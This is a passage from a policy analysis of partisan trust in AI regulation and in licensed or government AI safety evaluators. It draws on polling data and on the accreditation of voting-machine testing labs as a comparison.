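Confidence in the government fell more among Democrats than it rose among Republicans. Most Republicans still doubted the government in 2026, a year into a Republican administration.

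Polls that report only a national total can miss partisan shifts. A Fox News poll of 1,005 registered voters in January 2026 found that 63% lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly, a view Fox News (2026) describes as largely consistent since 2023. But Kasperowicz's *Regulate AI?* reported that Republicans were far more doubtful than Democrats in 2023. By 2026, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority (57%) had confidence in the government.

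Pew's surveys show the same pattern outside AI. Since the 1970s, trust in the government in Washington to do what is right has been higher in the party that holds the White House. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, that trust rose from 11% to 26% among Republicans and fell from 35% to 9% among Democrats.

Republicans and Democrats also differ in which governments they trust to regulate AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A favourable report from Britain's testing institute might therefore reassure Democrats more than one from the US government, and do little to reassure Republicans.

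Trust in an Under Secretary who licensed evaluators would probably follow this pattern. Many Democrats would distrust a licence from a Trump appointee, and many Republicans would distrust one from a Democratic successor. An evaluator that kept its licence under presidents of both parties would have a better claim to both sides' trust, but that could take years. The July FRONTIER text doesn't help, because its licences have no fixed term and a new administration wouldn't have to renew them.

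Private organisations can also acquire a partisan reputation. In 2024, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and two years later the gap was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Keeping evaluators outside the government therefore wouldn't guarantee that both parties see them the same way.

### Neither party has won the public's trust on AI

AI isn't yet as partisan as many other issues. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September, about four in ten trusted neither party to handle it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped. Two other September polls put different parties ahead. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported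 a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll, while Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic one.

Fewer Republicans approve of Trump's handling of AI policy than of his overall job performance. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, found that 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, and another 42% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 4% approved of his AI policy, as did 15% of independents. In December 2025, Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters how much they trusted the administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public. In its *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), 36% trusted the administration a great deal or a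 fair amount to do so, and 55% trusted it little or not at all.

Because so many people are undecided, an evaluator that started work soon might build a reputation before the parties take firm positions on it. It could quickly lose that chance if its first important verdict embarrassed one party.

### Support for testing is not trust in the result

Large majorities in both parties support many kinds of AI regulation. The next table includes surveys by three more organisations: the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (*Common Ground 2026*, 2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

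| Survey | Sample | What people supported | Dem. | Rep. | Ind. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | US adults | Keeping AI safety rules even if development slows | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| Maryland, February 2026 | 2,509 adults | A new federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% | not given |
| Maryland, February 2026 | 2,509 adults | A government-designed test for AI that makes important decisions about people | 82% | 78% | not given |
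| AIPI (advocate), June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Government safety testing of advanced models | 56% | 65% | 56% |
| AIPI (advocate), June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required rather than voluntary government review | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| AIPI (advocate), June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Standards led by the government rather than companies | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | The view that government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 61% |
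| Navigator (Democratic-aligned), October 2026 | Americans | More regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 56% |

In February 2026, 82% of Democrats in the Maryland survey wanted the government to design a test that certain AI programs must pass. That same month, 74% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The Maryland question covered only programs that decide things like loans and insurance claims, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. Still, many people evidently want a government test but doubt that this government would run it well. A law requiring such a test could be very popular even if half the country would dismiss the results.

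AIPI's results also suggest that some wording makes respondents think of the current president. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats when the question described testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, but less supportive when it asked whether review should be compulsory. The first gap was nine points, which is not much larger than chance could produce with only about 350 people from each party in the sample. None of AIPI's questions offered private evaluators as an alternative to the government and the companies.

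### Voting machines, a test of bipartisan licensing

The federal government already licenses private laboratories to test voting machines, a technology the two parties argue about. The Election Assistance Commission, which Congress created in 2002 after the disputed 2000 presidential election, issues the licenses. Congressional leaders of both parties recommend its four commissioners, and each party holds two seats when all are full. The commission needs three votes to act, so neither party can license a laboratory alone.

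A laboratory must first satisfy technical assessors from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also houses the federal AI testing office. The commissioners then vote on whether to accredit it. A voting machine manufacturer picks an accredited laboratory and pays it to test a system against the commission's published standards. The commission reviews the results, decides whether to certify the system and publishes the test report. States may use machines without a federal certificate, but most rely on the federal programme in some way.

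This is close to FRONTIER's plan for AI evaluators, except that a bipartisan commission does the licensing. It has the same weakness in how testing is paid for. In 2007 Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey proposed a bill under which manufacturers would pay into a common account and the commission would choose the laboratory at random, much as the researchers later did in Gujarat. Congress didn't pass it.

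The commission and the same two laboratories were in place for the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. Pew asked voters after each one whether officials had run the elections well:

| Said the elections were run well | Trump voters | Voters for the Democratic candidate |
|---|---|---|
| After Trump lost in 2020 | 21% | 94% |
| After Trump won in 2024 | 93% | 84% |

Nothing about the testing of voting machines changed enough to explain a 72-point rise in confidence among Trump voters. Most of them were probably reacting to the result and to what Trump said about it. Democrats' confidence fell much less when Kamala Harris lost, perhaps because she conceded and did not claim fraud. This suggests that party leaders can do a lot to protect or damage trust in a technical verdict, although two elections are too few to separate their influence from other differences between the parties.

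In early 2021, when people doubted the presidential vote count in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, the county hired both accredited laboratories to examine its voting machines. The laboratories found no sign of tampering. The Republican-led state senate wasn't satisfied and hired a firm called Cyber Ninjas, whose chief executive had promoted claims of fraud. The firm's hand count gave Joe Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Donald Trump 261 fewer.

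The firm's report raised doubts about thousands of ballots, so people who distrusted the election could focus on those and ignore its count, even though a favourable verdict from a hostile evaluator should in theory be especially convincing. In August 2023, CNN found that 69% of Republicans and people who lean Republican still thought Biden's win was illegitimate.

Officials appointed by the sitting president didn't have much protection either. In November 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency published a joint statement, signed by the commission's chairman among others, that called the election the most secure in American history. Five days later Trump fired the agency's director, whom he had appointed.

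The comparison is imperfect. Few voters have heard of the laboratories, and many of the fraud claims were about postal ballots, which machine testing can't settle. The loser of an election also has an obvious motive to reject the result, whereas a verdict on an AI model may not hurt either party. And we can't tell how much worse the distrust would have been if one party had controlled the licences. Still, the comparison suggests that a bipartisan licensor isn't enough to win acceptance once a party's leader attacks the result.

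Bipartisanship also slowed the commission down. From late 2010 until early 2015, it had too few members to vote, so it couldn't adopt new standards. A four-year halt like this would make an AI licensor ineffective.

### Where the political camps stand

Members of both parties have sponsored proposals for licensed private AI evaluators and for government ones. The White House has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

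Twenty organisations signed the September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. Most of the better-known signatories, such as Common Cause and Public Citizen, are liberal or describe themselves as nonpartisan, but the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too. The letter said that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", but it didn't choose between licensed firms and government inspectors, which probably made it easier for such different groups to sign. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests AI models and could gain work from compulsory audits.

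Right-leaning critics of a new bureaucracy disagree about whether an industry body like FINRA would be better. Morgan and the Cato Institute oppose one, while Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, would make membership voluntary at first and have Congress require it later. He notes that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join such a body until 1983. His plan would avoid an early fight over federal power, but developers could stay out while membership was voluntary.

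Thomas argued in April that a supervised industry body was the easiest kind of regulation to pass. People who want fast innovation need votes from safety advocates to override state AI laws, and safety advocates need the industry to stop blocking enforceable rules. An industry body could give each side part of what it wants. That bargain looked weaker by December. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, so innovation advocates would get little of the preemption that was supposed to win their support.

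A bipartisan Senate bill may also be harder to write than the polls suggest. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one as early as the following week. But in early December, none of the three leading proposals was a bipartisan Senate bill.

### Splitting the appointments between the parties

In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Experience with voting machines suggests they might trust its decisions less than that figure implies. The president can also now probably fire a bipartisan commission's members at will.

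Congress could still require votes from both parties before a bipartisan commission revoked an evaluator's licence. A similar commission could oversee a government testing office, but it would be responsible for the office's findings, so its members would have more reason to fight over them.

A simpler step for a government office is to write it into law. After AIPI told people that CAISI existed only by executive action and that a future administration could weaken it, 67% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 57% of independents said Congress should authorise it. A statute would make the office harder to abolish, though the White House could still influence its staff, as it reportedly has this year.

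An industry body needs directors from outside the industry more urgently than it needs a balance of Democrats and Republicans. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought AI companies' proposals to regulate themselves were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. According to Thomas, a share-trading scandal in 1994 led the SEC to require greater diversity on the boards of financial industry bodies, including seats for the public. It isn't clear how much that increased investors' trust.

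### Using evaluators that different people trust

Another approach is to have two evaluators with different reputations examine the same model, since no evaluator will satisfy everyone. In the earlier example, after one evaluator passed a model, one group put the danger at 2.4% and the other at 14.9%. If the groups see a second evaluator the other way round, each group thinks one of the evaluators passes 10% of unsafe models and the other passes 70%.

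If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, each group expects 14 of the example's 200 unsafe models (200 × 10% × 70%) and all 800 safe ones to pass both evaluators. Both groups therefore put the chance that a model is unsafe after passing both at 14/814, or 1.7%, even though they still disagree completely about the evaluators.

Some experimental evidence supports using unlikely messengers. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways of correcting the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. A correction from a Republican politician, who had no partisan reason to defend the reform, worked best, and it worked on members of both parties. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by showing people the same evaluation report under the names of different evaluators and licensors.

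Licensed private evaluators suit this approach best. The licensor could approve firms with different outlooks and require each developer to use two of them. That might also help with the attacks on METR, since its critics could read the other firm's findings. A government office normally has one set of leaders and publishes one verdict, though it could let outside evaluators observe its tests. An industry body could do the same, but its observers would need to be free to publish dissents.

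If one evaluator passes a model and the other fails it, each side may believe the one it prefers. The licensor could reduce this risk by making the two firms agree on their tests beforehand and explain any difference in their results. Choosing firms for their political reputation could also mean accepting a less competent one. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, this could be a serious problem.

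### Publishing the methods

If an evaluator publishes how it works, people can judge it without trusting its politics. Verasight found that 89% of adults wanted developers to disclose their safety-test results. But the Election Assistance Commission published both its standards and its laboratories' reports, which hardly anybody reads, and Republican confidence still collapsed in 2020.

Publishing evaluations mainly helps specialists and journalists, who can find mistakes and tell everyone else. Dangerous details would have to stay secret, particularly in tests for biological weapons. A government office or a licensor could show those details to cleared staff from both parties in Congress, so the party out of power could at least check what the administration was telling the public. Private evaluators could do the same if the law allowed it. An industry body would have to persuade its members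 to let politicians read about their weaknesses.
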